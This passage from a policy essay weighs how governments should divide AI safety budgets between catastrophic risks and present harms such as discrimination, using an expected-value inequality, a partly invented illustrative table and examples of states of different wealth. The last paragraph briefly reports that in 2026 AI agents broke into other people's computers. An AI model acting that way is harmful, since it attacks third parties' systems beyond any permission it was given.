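The expected-value calculation also gives no extra weight to irreversible losses. A government can at least partly compensate people for a wrongly refused benefit and change the program that refused it. After a permanent catastrophe, either nobody would be left or the survivors would lack the power to correct the mistake. This favours spending more on safety than the expected values suggest, though some present harms, such as a missed diagnosis, are also irreversible for the person who suffers them.

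The figure of 1.2 also does not account for who bears the harm. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the dangers to people's rights are greatest for already disadvantaged groups, including ethnic minorities. The figure would rise if a minister gave extra weight to people who are already badly treated, and fall if the minister counted future generations.

### A leading state, a middle-sized state and a poor one

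The same inequality gives different answers in different countries. The values in the first two columns of numbers are again invented.

| State | Assumed *r* | Value of a pound on present harms | *s* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading, and others join in | +0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Leading, and others free-ride | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.58 |
| Middle-sized | 0 | 1.2 | 0.17 |
| Poor | 0 | 2 | 0.50 |

A leading state's results depend heavily on how other states react, so it has good reason to choose work that makes it easier for them to follow. Free testing software and joint tests probably do this better than a secret assessment. Its partners also need to believe the work will continue. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* recommends that Congress permanently authorise the American testing agency in law and fund it adequately, which would make the agency harder for a new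 president to abandon.

Britain is a leading state in research but does not control the technology. Researchers told MPs in July 2026 that the country could not rely on access to the most advanced AI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). If companies or the American government withdrew that access, British testers would lose much of what they can offer partners, and *r* would probably fall.

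A middle-sized state can expect few others to copy it, so *r* is close to zero and the decision depends on *s*. The state can raise *s* by choosing projects carefully. For example, a test of how an AI agent behaves in a national health system may reveal both a security flaw and worse treatment of some patients, while a small copy of another country's alignment programme would do much less for patients.

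Such states may also get more from the regulators they already have. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) recorded 144 bodies that govern general-purpose AI, of which only nine were dedicated AI regulators. Four in five existed before they were given AI duties. Eleven jurisdictions had a safety institute or similar body, but none of these had enforcement powers. The paper suggests that middle powers may be regulating how people use AI by design, and not because they tried and failed to regulate frontier models. If so, a few AI specialists at the health or banking regulator could be more useful than a new institute whose findings no one has to act on.

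In a poor state, a pound spent on present harms may buy much more, because nobody has yet done the basic work. If that pound is worth 2, at least half of any safety work has to help reduce present harms to justify the money. Frontier research will rarely meet that standard, and the state can read other countries' papers for free. Testing models in local languages might meet it, since the same tests can show whether models help with crime, leak personal data or give bad medical advice.

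Several poor states could also share the cost. Segun and colleagues propose one AI safety institute for Africa that would build on Kenya's international work, test models developed on the continent and study the risks there. If ten countries each paid a tenth, each would get access to a team it could not afford alone, though they would have to agree on whose problems came first.

Richer partners may offer help too. On 17 July 2026 President Xi promised cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new Chinese-backed organisation, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Foreign computing power or training could let a government do much more with a small budget. It might also lead the few local specialists to work on the foreign partner's priorities, so a government should decide what it wants to test before it accepts.

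### Protecting the less dramatic duty

Whichever remit a government chooses, it can stop an alarming risk from absorbing the money meant for a less dramatic one. English councils, for example, receive a ring-fenced grant for public health, which they can't simply spend on road repairs. A government could similarly ring-fence a tenth of an AI institute's budget for work on discrimination and fraud. This would stop the director from moving that money, but not the finance ministry from cutting the whole budget.

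Parliament can instead give a body a separate legal duty, but Britain's equality commission shows the weakness of relying on that alone. Stephenson told the human rights committee that the government froze the commission's budget in 2012 at the minimum it then needed for its statutory functions. By her figures, the freeze cut the budget by 35 percent over ten years. The commission has also taken on more work since 2012, such as duties on reporting the gender pay gap.

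If she is right, the commission would need about £26 million a year to buy what £17.1 million bought at the start of that decade. The extra £9 million is less than a quarter of the annual value of the AI Security Institute's October increase, if ministers spread that increase over three years. A law could require the government to recalculate such a minimum every few years, allowing for inflation and new duties. The government might still fund the commission below the minimum, since Britain put its aid target into law and later cut aid below it.

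Publishing what a body spends on each type of risk is cheaper and easier. Aid donors report their spending by category, so outsiders know how much British aid is spent on refugees within Britain. The figures let people argue about that use of the money, though they did not prevent it. An AI institute could publish its spending on cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, fraud and discrimination, with a separate line for work that serves several of these. A government could use that line to make its first real estimate of *s*. Someone outside the institute should check the categories, because staff who want to protect a project will be tempted to file it under whichever category ministers favour.

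Strictly reserving staff for one subject makes it harder to respond to an emergency. If the UK institute had reserved a tenth of its staff for work on discrimination, it could not have moved them in the summer of 2026 to investigate AI agents that were breaking into other people's computers. A government could allow such transfers for a fixed period, provided that the institute reports them to Parliament and returns the staff afterwards.
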